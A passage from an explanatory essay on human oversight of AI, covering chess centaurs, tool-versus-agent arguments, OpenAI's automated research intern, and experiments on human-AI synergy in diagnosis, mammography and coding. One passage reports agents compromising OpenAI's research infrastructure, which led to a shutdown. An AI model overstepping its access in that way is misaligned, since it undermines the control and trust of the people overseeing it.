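| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 1.2 | about 1.1 moves worse |

The partnership has synergy in the first row. In the second, the player does best to leave the engine alone. The player is no worse at chess, but the engine now makes hardly any mistakes, and a player who looks for mistakes to correct risks introducing new ones.

In correspondence chess, players may take days over a move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. People still choose the openings and decide which lines the engine should analyze for hours. Almost all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. Either the human work no longer adds much, or both sides now play so well that it seldom changes the result. Licklider expected his human-machine partnership to be an interim stage, and for Kasparov's centaurs that stage was fairly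 short.

Chess is an imperfect guide to other work because both players can see the whole board, and the rules set the goal and decide who won. A programmer or a doctor often knows things about the situation that nobody has told the machine, and may change their mind about the goal halfway through. People can therefore stay useful for longer in such work than they did in chess, even when the machine has more technical skill.

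Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do, but the table gives a repaired move and a spoiled move equal weight. With a coding agent, refusing a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a destructive one may lose a database. If each poor move in the second row did 100 times as much damage as a spoiled good one, the player would prevent 5 units of damage and cause only 1.2, and so would be well worth having. A human check may therefore remain useful as the success rate rises, depending on how bad the remaining errors are and whether the person can still recognise them.

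A bad process is easier to recognise in chess, where a team that loses a game learns within hours that its process failed, whereas an office may use one for years without finding out. Chess players also kept their skill because ordinary tournaments ban computer help, so players have to practise without it. Kasparov thought engines had even produced stronger young players by giving children a top-level opponent at home. Bainbridge's plant operators had no such protection against losing their skill, and most people who work with AI today don't either.

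### Designing for the moment when the machine is wrong

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld, Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gave designers advice for products that will sometimes be wrong. The team condensed more than 150 recommendations from two decades of research and industry into 18 guidelines, then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of them in 20 popular products.

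Two of the guidelines say that users should be able to easily dismiss or ignore a service they don't want, and to easily edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. A suggested line of code that disappears when the programmer keeps typing meets the first. A voice assistant meets the second if it sets a reminder and then shows it on screen with a way to change the time. Under a related guideline, a system should do less, or ask, when the user's goal is unclear, as LookOut did when it showed a whole week.

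People can dismiss a suggestion just by knowing that they did not want it, but to correct it they have to know what is wrong. A person who asked for a reminder at three and sees "5:00 pm" notices the error at once. However, a person who asked for a summary of a 60-page contract may not know that the third paragraph is false, and an edit button does not help if they have not seen the mistake. The practitioners' study could establish that the guidelines made sense across products, but it did not test how often users noticed the errors that the guidelines would help them correct.

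Some actions, such as payments, also cannot always be undone. Designers who wrote for recommendation feeds and voice assistants could mostly assume that a wrong result would do little damage before the user dealt with it, but that assumption does not hold for agents with access to live systems.

Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate scales so that designers could aim for high levels of both, and gave the phone camera as an example. It sets the focus, exposure and shutter speed automatically, while the person points it, sees a preview, decides when to take the picture and can edit or delete it afterwards. He warned that a system with too much automation may act without people knowing, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, where an automatic system that pilots had not known about pushed the nose down. He also warned that too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a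 simple interlock would prevent.

The camera shows that a machine can combine high automation with high human control. Its user can also judge the output by looking at it, which isn't true of many machines. Someone who doesn't understand exposure can still see that a face is too dark. An AI agent that changes 50 files can offer just as many controls, such as pause, reject and restore, but its user may still be unable to tell which files need attention. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the user then has causal power but little epistemic access. Designers can achieve the combination Shneiderman describes when results are easy to inspect, and much of their work is making them so. He also wanted audit trails and independent oversight, which let people other than the user check the system.

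### Why tools become agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for leaving the final decision to people in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute, a research organisation, worried about very powerful AI systems pursuing their own goals, and he criticised it because he thought it had overlooked a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which is far better than a person at planning routes. It suggests a good route, and the driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it.

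Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by what they do after working out which action would score highest on some measure. An agent carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the recommended action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. He expected that people could build even very capable systems as tools, and thought this would avoid much of the danger because a person would read the plan before anything happened.

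Karnofsky's case for tools depends on the summary a user sees before approving a plan. A driver can see on a map that a route goes through a closed road or the wrong town. But a plan with 1,000 technical steps needs a much shorter summary, and the user has to trust that it leaves out nothing important. Someone who approves every plan because the summaries have always looked sensible is still using a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but gets very little of the protection he wanted from it.

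Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, raised a different objection to the proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He accepted that tools might be safer but doubted that people would keep using them. Agents are worth more, he argued, because they don't wait for a person. If each of 20 steps takes a machine one minute and a person five minutes to approve, the job takes two hours with approvals and 20 minutes without. Firms that remove the approvals will undercut firms that keep them. He also argued that a system that can choose its own actions will learn better than one that only answers questions, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how to use its computing time.

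Coding products have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. The assistants of 2021 suggested lines for programmers to accept, while the agents of 2025 and 2026 edit files and run commands. Anthropic has made a mode with few approval prompts the default in Claude Code for many customers. It is less clear from Gwern's argument how far the pressure toward autonomy goes. Suppose an approval costs $5 of a reviewer's time, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. The approval pays for itself if the average harmful action costs more than $10,000, because 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 is $5. A sensible firm would then keep approvals for payments and deletions in live systems, and drop them for most file edits.

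That works only if whoever saves the $5 also bears the $10,000 loss. When a customer or a stranger bears it, competition pushes the firm to remove checks that are worth having. This seems to be the strongest part of Gwern's case, and a better summary of the kind Karnofsky describes would not solve the problem.

### Copilots, coworkers and the small print

Companies selling these systems have mostly described them with words for people. Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as "your AI pair programmer". Microsoft followed with a "copilot for work" in 2023. In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office tasks, and compared using it to leaving messages for a coworker.

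In pair programming, one programmer types while the other reviews each line, and the two regularly swap. An airline copilot is qualified to fly the aircraft, cross-checks the captain and can lose their licence. Both terms describe an arrangement in which two people check each other's work and are both responsible for the result.

AI companies have also warned users that their products can make mistakes. GitHub told its first users that suggested code might not work or even make sense, that they should test and review it like any other code, and that the developer was always in charge. Microsoft said its 2023 copilot would sometimes be right and sometimes "usefully wrong", with the user in control as the author. OpenAI tells people, in a line under ChatGPT's text box, that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Anthropic warned Cowork users that the agent could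 delete local files if instructed to, and might misread an instruction, so they should give very clear guidance.

A company can honestly make both statements, because a product may save a lot of work and still need checking. But the name implies that the machine does half of the reviewing, while the notice leaves all of it, and the responsibility, to the user. The notice also does not explain which information is important, how to check it, or how much of the promised time saving will remain afterwards. "Usefully wrong" is a fair description of a clumsy first draft, where the author will see the mistake, but a poor description of a wrong figure that the author of a report believes.

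In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, objected to terms like "collaboration" for the use of AI. He thought the metaphor misleading because it presents a product as a colleague. His more original complaint was that it credits AI systems with human labour. The systems depend on people who write the training text, label data and filter out disturbing material, often for low pay in poorer countries, and saying that a user "collaborates" with the AI leaves those people out. He preferred to call AI a tool or an instrument, which he considered more accurate and fairer.

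Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in *Collaborative Systems* (1996) that collaboration is a particular way of working, in which the parties share a goal, fit their separate actions into a joint plan, and help each other when something goes wrong. A designer can check whether a system does these things without deciding whether it is a person, and a product described as collaborative can fail to meet the definition. In *Human-AI Collaboration Is Not Very Collaborative Yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues reviewed studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that in most of them, the system made a recommendation and the person accepted or rejected it.

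Grosz's definition is a reasonably good answer to the charge that "collaboration" is inaccurate. "Tool" is also inaccurate, because an agent may choose its next 50 steps, unlike a hammer, and a user who thinks of it as a hammer may watch it too little. Sarkar is right that the usual talk of collaboration leaves out the hidden workers, and Grosz's definition does not fix that. Whichever word is used, people should remain fully responsible for the result, because an AI system cannot be blamed, sued or dismissed as a human collaborator can.

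### Making room for people

By 2026, the most capable agents seemed to work best when people left them to work alone. In April, Anthropic published a system card describing the tests and behaviour of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Early testers told the company that, for the first time, they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours. The benefits were less clear when people used the model interactively, in a "hands-on-keyboard" pattern, and some users found it too slow. Anthropic concluded that long, autonomous sessions showed the model's coding ability better.

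Thinking Machines Lab's May 2026 announcement, *Interaction Models*, quotes that passage as a sign of what is wrong with the industry. The company, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, argues that users can rarely specify everything at the start and walk away. It says people are being pushed out of work that still needs them "because the interface has no room for them", and compares the usual way of working with AI models to settling a serious disagreement by email.

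Its diagnosis starts with how models take turns. An ordinary model receives nothing until the user has finished typing or speaking, and it takes in nothing new while answering unless the user interrupts. Voice products hide this with extra software that guesses when a speaker has finished, but that software is much less capable than the model.

Thinking Machines Lab replaced conversational turns with slices of time. About five times a second, its model processes 200 milliseconds of incoming sound, video and text and generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. It can therefore speak while the user speaks, or react to something on camera without a spoken cue. This schedule leaves no time for long reasoning, so a second model does that in the background. The first model sends it the full conversation, keeps talking to the user, and uses the results in its replies as they arrive.

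The design could help with oversight. A person who notices an agent going wrong can object at once, while the mistake is still easy to correct, and can explain by pointing and talking. This makes the user more like Engelbart's architect, who saw the effect of each change within moments, than like a programmer reading a finished set of edits. However, the background model still does the long tasks. The user follows that work through the fast model's running commentary, and can object only to what the commentary includes.

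The company's benchmark results are mostly about timing and following instructions. OpenAI's competing voice model appears here in its fastest and its most thorough setting:

| Measure | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, fastest | OpenAI, most thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (seconds, lower is better) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 |
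| Spoken conversation and instructions | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 |
| Written instructions | 89.7 | 89.6 | 95.2 |

The new model responds faster and handles interruptions far better, but OpenAI's slower setting follows instructions more accurately. To test interruptions, the testers played prerecorded audio to the models. The company also devised tests of whether a model speaks at the right moment or counts repeated exercises on video. None of these tests measures whether users catch more of the machine's errors or catch them sooner.

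In the company's examples, however, the user asks the model to correct them, by interrupting when they say something wrong, correcting their pronunciation, or telling them when they have written a bug. Such checks may be very useful, but the claim that people need more room in the work is mainly about their knowledge and judgement reaching the machine. It is also uncertain how well the model can spot bugs, since The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* points out that the light processing of images could make it harder for the model to pick up fine detail such as text.

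Anthropic's system card supports Thinking Machines Lab's diagnosis less than the quotation suggests. The complaint that Anthropic passed on was about speed, and Thinking Machines Lab admits that its own larger models are still too slow for live interaction. On the next page, Anthropic reports that the model's mistakes can be subtler and take longer to verify, and that several engineers found the bottleneck was now their own ability to check and steer its work. The model's notes also often assumed context that a reader lacked. A faster conversation might help with the notes, because the engineer could ask about them, but it would not shorten the time needed to find a change that breaks something else without being noticed. These reports are users' impressions, without counts, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from the interface and how much from the difficulty of the work.

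Thinking Machines Lab has since released models of a more familiar kind. In July it released *Inkling* (2026), a general model with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that others can adapt it. The company presented it as part of a mission to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". Inkling 2 Small followed in November. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company trained it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, left out audio, and acknowledged that it was not fully optimised for conversation. This is consistent with Gwern's argument, but a company can sell one model for long tasks and another for live work, and in May Thinking Machines Lab planned to release larger interaction models later in the year.

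Former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google founded the startup Humans& in 2025. Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, reports that the company raised $480 million when it was three months old, though the article's text gives the valuation as $4.48 billion. Its software is meant to help people work with each other, with AI assisting in searches and similar tasks. The company plans to train models to ask users questions and remember the answers. The founders have compared the idea to an instant-messaging service with AI in the conversation, and they see people and machines as complementary.

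When a group uses an AI assistant, the person who receives a claim may not be the one who can check it. Suppose the assistant tells a designer that an engineer needs another week. The designer cannot tell whether that is right, but the engineer can, and will correct a mistake if both can read the message. If the assistant instead tells the designer privately, relying on something it stored last month, neither may notice the mistake. Even when several people can read a message, each may assume that someone else has checked it. In January the company had an aim and a great deal of money but no product on the market, so there was no evidence yet of which of these would happen.

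OpenAI has been more willing to say that the human share of the work will shrink. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

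OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened to help the intern at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. An intervention could be a researcher catching a serious error or changing their mind about the colour of a chart. Even so, people usually did more on these tasks than give an instruction and collect the result.

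It is unclear whether people can keep this up. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who spent the whole day checking would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and researchers also have other work to do. They therefore have to choose what to check. The ratio does not prove that they check too little, since some agent time is surely spent waiting or on routine tasks.

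OpenAI's managers have stopped particular activities after harm occurred. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, further restrictions on its Astra model cut the computing allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved so much work to other models that the total allocation hardly changed.

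OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Licklider reserved the choice of questions for people, and people still make that choice in OpenAI's description of its intern.

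## Experiments on whether people and AI do better together

Licklider left the judging of results to people, and OpenAI does the same in its account of its research intern. Whether that judgement improves a machine's answers depends on how often people overrule the machine correctly and how often they do so wrongly, and experimenters can measure both.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A person then reviews every answer and can change it. The person corrects 40% of the wrong answers, which adds 40 right ones, but makes 5% of the right answers wrong, which loses 45. That leaves 895 right answers, five fewer than the system got alone.

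Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *c* for the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* for the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

joint accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The reviewer helps only if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves the condition that (1 − *a*) × *c* must be greater than *a* × *s*, which just means that the person must repair more answers than they spoil. Dividing by *a* gives the break-even:

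*s* < *c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*

When *a* is 0.9, the fraction is one ninth, so the share spoiled must stay under one ninth of the share corrected. The limit tightens quickly as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Share spoiled must stay under | Limit for a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3/7 of the share corrected | 17.1% |
| 80% | 1/4 | 10% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 1/19 | 2.1% |
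| 99% | 1/99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer whose habits stay the same will therefore turn from a help into a burden at some point, as chess players did.

For synergy, the person and the AI have to make different mistakes. Suppose the AI answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the person answers 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 72% of questions, only the AI on 18%, only the person on 8%, and neither on 2%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 98%. But if the person also misses every question the AI misses, the person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes, and the best possible joint score is the AI's own 90%.

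Even when the person and the AI make different mistakes, the person has to know when to overrule the AI. In the example with unrelated mistakes, the two disagree on 26% of questions. The person would score 80% by always keeping their own answer, 90% by always accepting the AI's, and 85% by tossing a coin whenever they disagree. To beat the AI, the person must settle more than 18 out of every 26 disagreements correctly, or about 69%.

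*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that showed both outcomes. It used the same screen layout, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI for different tasks. Participants saw the AI's prediction and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was for that type of case.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
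| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors that the AI made per 100 pictures, or 63%, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, they changed at least 4 of every 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the hotel figures, since people who are right 55% of the time do little better than guessing and have little basis for overruling the AI.

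### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which a person and an AI system worked on a task together. A paper had to report how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough statistics to compare them. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between the pair and a baseline.

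They used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Dividing by the spread lets them pool results from tasks scored differently.

On average, the human-AI pairs did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). AI therefore helped people without producing synergy, and using the stronger partner by itself would have given better results on the outcomes that the experimenters measured. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. They found no such signs for synergy.

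The averages combine two very different results, depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), though much better than the person. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the weaker partner often decided whose judgment to follow.

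The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. There is good evidence that the pairs did relatively better at creating than at deciding, but weak evidence that they outperformed the better partner at creating. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can take over, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and someone then had to choose between the two. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, and their average effect was also positive but far too uncertain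 to support a conclusion.

Most of these systems were older predictive models, not the chatbots people now use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall gain or loss. One could reasonably have hoped that the losses were limited to older technology.

More capable AI does not seem to have made synergy the normal result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI only, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI pairs outperformed the human alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Compared with the human or AI alone, whichever did better, the pairs again did worse, at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the old and new synergy figures overlap, so the results do not show that partnerships have got worse.

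The new synergy figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because the studies behind the other 91% did not measure how the AI performed alone. Without that measurement, a researcher can show that people did better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. The pooled studies are also all peer-reviewed, and such work takes time to publish, so probably few of them tested the newest models.

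AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and its three human authors checked 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and admit that the agents may have missed studies or copied statistics wrongly. The main results agree with the earlier, hand-made analysis, which gives some reassurance about them but less about the finer comparisons. In one of those comparisons, pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports what the 2024 paper could only suggest from three experiments, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

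The findings on explanations are more mixed. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger gain over the human alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the earlier data, points to feedback as a possible reason. Pairs tended to show synergy when participants received explanations and later learned whether the answers had been right, but tended to do worse than the better partner alone when participants received explanations without this feedback. A plausible reason is that people can only learn which explanations to believe by seeing how the answers turn out. The re-analysis describes its evidence on feedback as tentative, but if it is right, many experiments have tested people's skill at overruling the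 AI without giving them a chance to acquire it.

### Doctors with an AI opinion

Some of the best trials come from medicine, and their results differ. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 generalist physicians from family, internal and emergency medicine to work through written cases. One group, chosen at random, could use a large language model (a system trained on text that answers in ordinary language) as well as their usual reference sources, while the others had only the usual sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, each physician had an hour for up to six cases and was scored on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

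The physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. One possible explanation for why access helped so little is that the physicians had little skill or experience in prompting a language model, which *From Tool to Teammate* took as the starting point for a later trial. They may also have read good answers and preferred their own. The total scores do not distinguish between failing to get the right diagnosis from the model and rejecting it, and these problems would need different remedies.

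GPT-4 is now an old model, and written cases suit a language model unusually well because somebody has already asked the patient the right questions and written down the answers. Goh and colleagues' figures also aren't representative of every such trial. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the results of the early trials as divergent.

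A much larger trial took place in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers a records system with a built-in language model, and 51 the same system without it. Together they saw 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

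This trial is better evidence about care than any set of written cases, and it also shows how hard such evidence is to get. About 98% of patients did well by this measure whichever system the officer used, which left the AI little room to help. The trial found no sign of harm. It had no group that the AI treated alone, so it could not test for synergy.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk about it by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team took part. The AI model was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking diseased cases above healthy ones, but on average the radiologists became no more accurate when they saw its predictions. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", giving a machine's output less weight than it deserves, which is roughly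 the opposite of automation bias.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 1. The AI then reports a finding that is nine times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. The odds should become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A radiologist who gives the finding half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only three (the square root of nine) and reaches a probability of 75%, which may still be too low for the radiologist to act on.

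According to Rajpurkar, assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and the AI's uncertain predictions made readings worse. He proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would leave the decision about when to rely on the AI to whoever designs the workflow rather than to individual clinicians. He also warned that averages hide the fact that the same assistance helps some doctors and harms others.

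### Reorganising breast screening around the AI

Swedish researchers tested a similar but more cautious redesign in the MASAI trial of breast screening. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, a commercial AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

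The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, about what the rule would produce if a tenth of the mammograms scored 10. In that case, 100 women would need 90 single readings and 10 double readings, for a total of 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The ratio is 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

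Finding more cancers at screening is not a sufficient test, since the radiologists might have missed others that surfaced later. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

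| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. It passed, with a ratio of 0.88 and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University and AusDoc both announced 12% fewer interval cancers, which matches the counts (82 with AI against 93 without). But the confidence interval also includes a rise of up to 18%, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. It shows that radiologists using AI could do a little over half the usual reading without a large rise in missed cancers, and that they caught a larger share at screening.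 Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

MASAI had no group screened by AI alone, so it shows a gain over human readers but cannot show synergy. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). A radiologist may therefore add a little to the AI, but the two intervals overlap.

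In MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI helped mainly by deciding which mammograms a second radiologist would also read, which addresses the problem that a reviewer cannot give every case the same care. The drawback is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader. Because the procedure changed the allocation of readers and added the marks at the same time, the trial cannot show which of the two helped. Its success fits *AutoAnalysis*'s finding on divided work better than it fits the usual experiment, in which a person reads a machine's opinion and decides whether to accept it.

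### What developers believed and what the clock recorded

In medicine, an outside expert can usually score the result, but a person at work more often has to rely on their own impression of whether AI is helping. Programmers have turned out to be poor judges of this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced developers in early 2025. The developers brought 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

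The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers measured the change as:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, they believed AI had reduced their time by about 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

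Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing the result to all uses of AI. The study had just 16 developers, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had demanding standards. The slowdown applies to the tools and conditions of early 2025, but the developers' misjudgment is of more lasting interest, because they did the work themselves and still believed AI had sped them up.

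METR started a follow-up study in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they distrust its results. For ten developers from the original study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

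Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured saving too low. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, AI helps with only two of the remaining seven, and the researchers measure a saving of 14%.

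METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures suggest, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Timing their work had also become difficult, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically estimated a threefold increase in their speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the 2025 trial. That trial is a reason to doubt the threefold figure, but tools have improved too much since then to assume that the respondents were slower.

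A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back awkward tasks. However, the pilot only compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

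### Responsibility, long use and the choice of cases

Physicians who get a written case wrong in a study harm nobody, whereas in a clinic they answer to the patient. Sánchez observes that AI spreads accountability among the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the user. This might make people check the AI's advice more carefully, or it might make following that advice seem easier to defend. Average accuracy also does not measure how much damage each error does, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

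Researchers may not time the person who is responsible for the work. METR's first trial counted the hours developers spent on their own code, including changes after review, but not the hours their colleagues spent reviewing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity without an equal rise in finished software. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

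Most experiments are also short. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors who had got used to AI found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. That study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. But Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss, and a trial that measures only how doctors perform with AI would miss it. Long use could also improve a partnership, if people find out whether the machine's answers were right and learn when to overrule it.

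Finally, participants or researchers have to choose the cases, and their choices can make a test differ from ordinary work. A participant in METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks because he feared having to do them without AI, and had submitted neat, well-defined ones. At the cancer rate in the MASAI trial, a set of 100 mammograms would usually contain one cancer or none, so researchers have to add more for a laboratory test. The readers then know that there are cancers to find, and they don't go through the long runs of normal images in which attention lapses.

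## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

To test whether people catch a machine's errors, experimenters usually show them its suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how many people accept the wrong ones. With coding agents, they can replace a harmless request with a dangerous one. Adding extra cancers to a set of mammograms tests how well radiologists read images, but not whether they would accept a machine's mistake.

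The number of errors people catch is hard to interpret without two other figures. The first is how often people reject correct suggestions, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. The second is how well people do without the machine. If 60 of 100 people accept a wrong answer from an AI system, but 45 of 100 would have given the same wrong answer by themselves, the system has added only 15 mistakes. Few experiments so far report all three figures.

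### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

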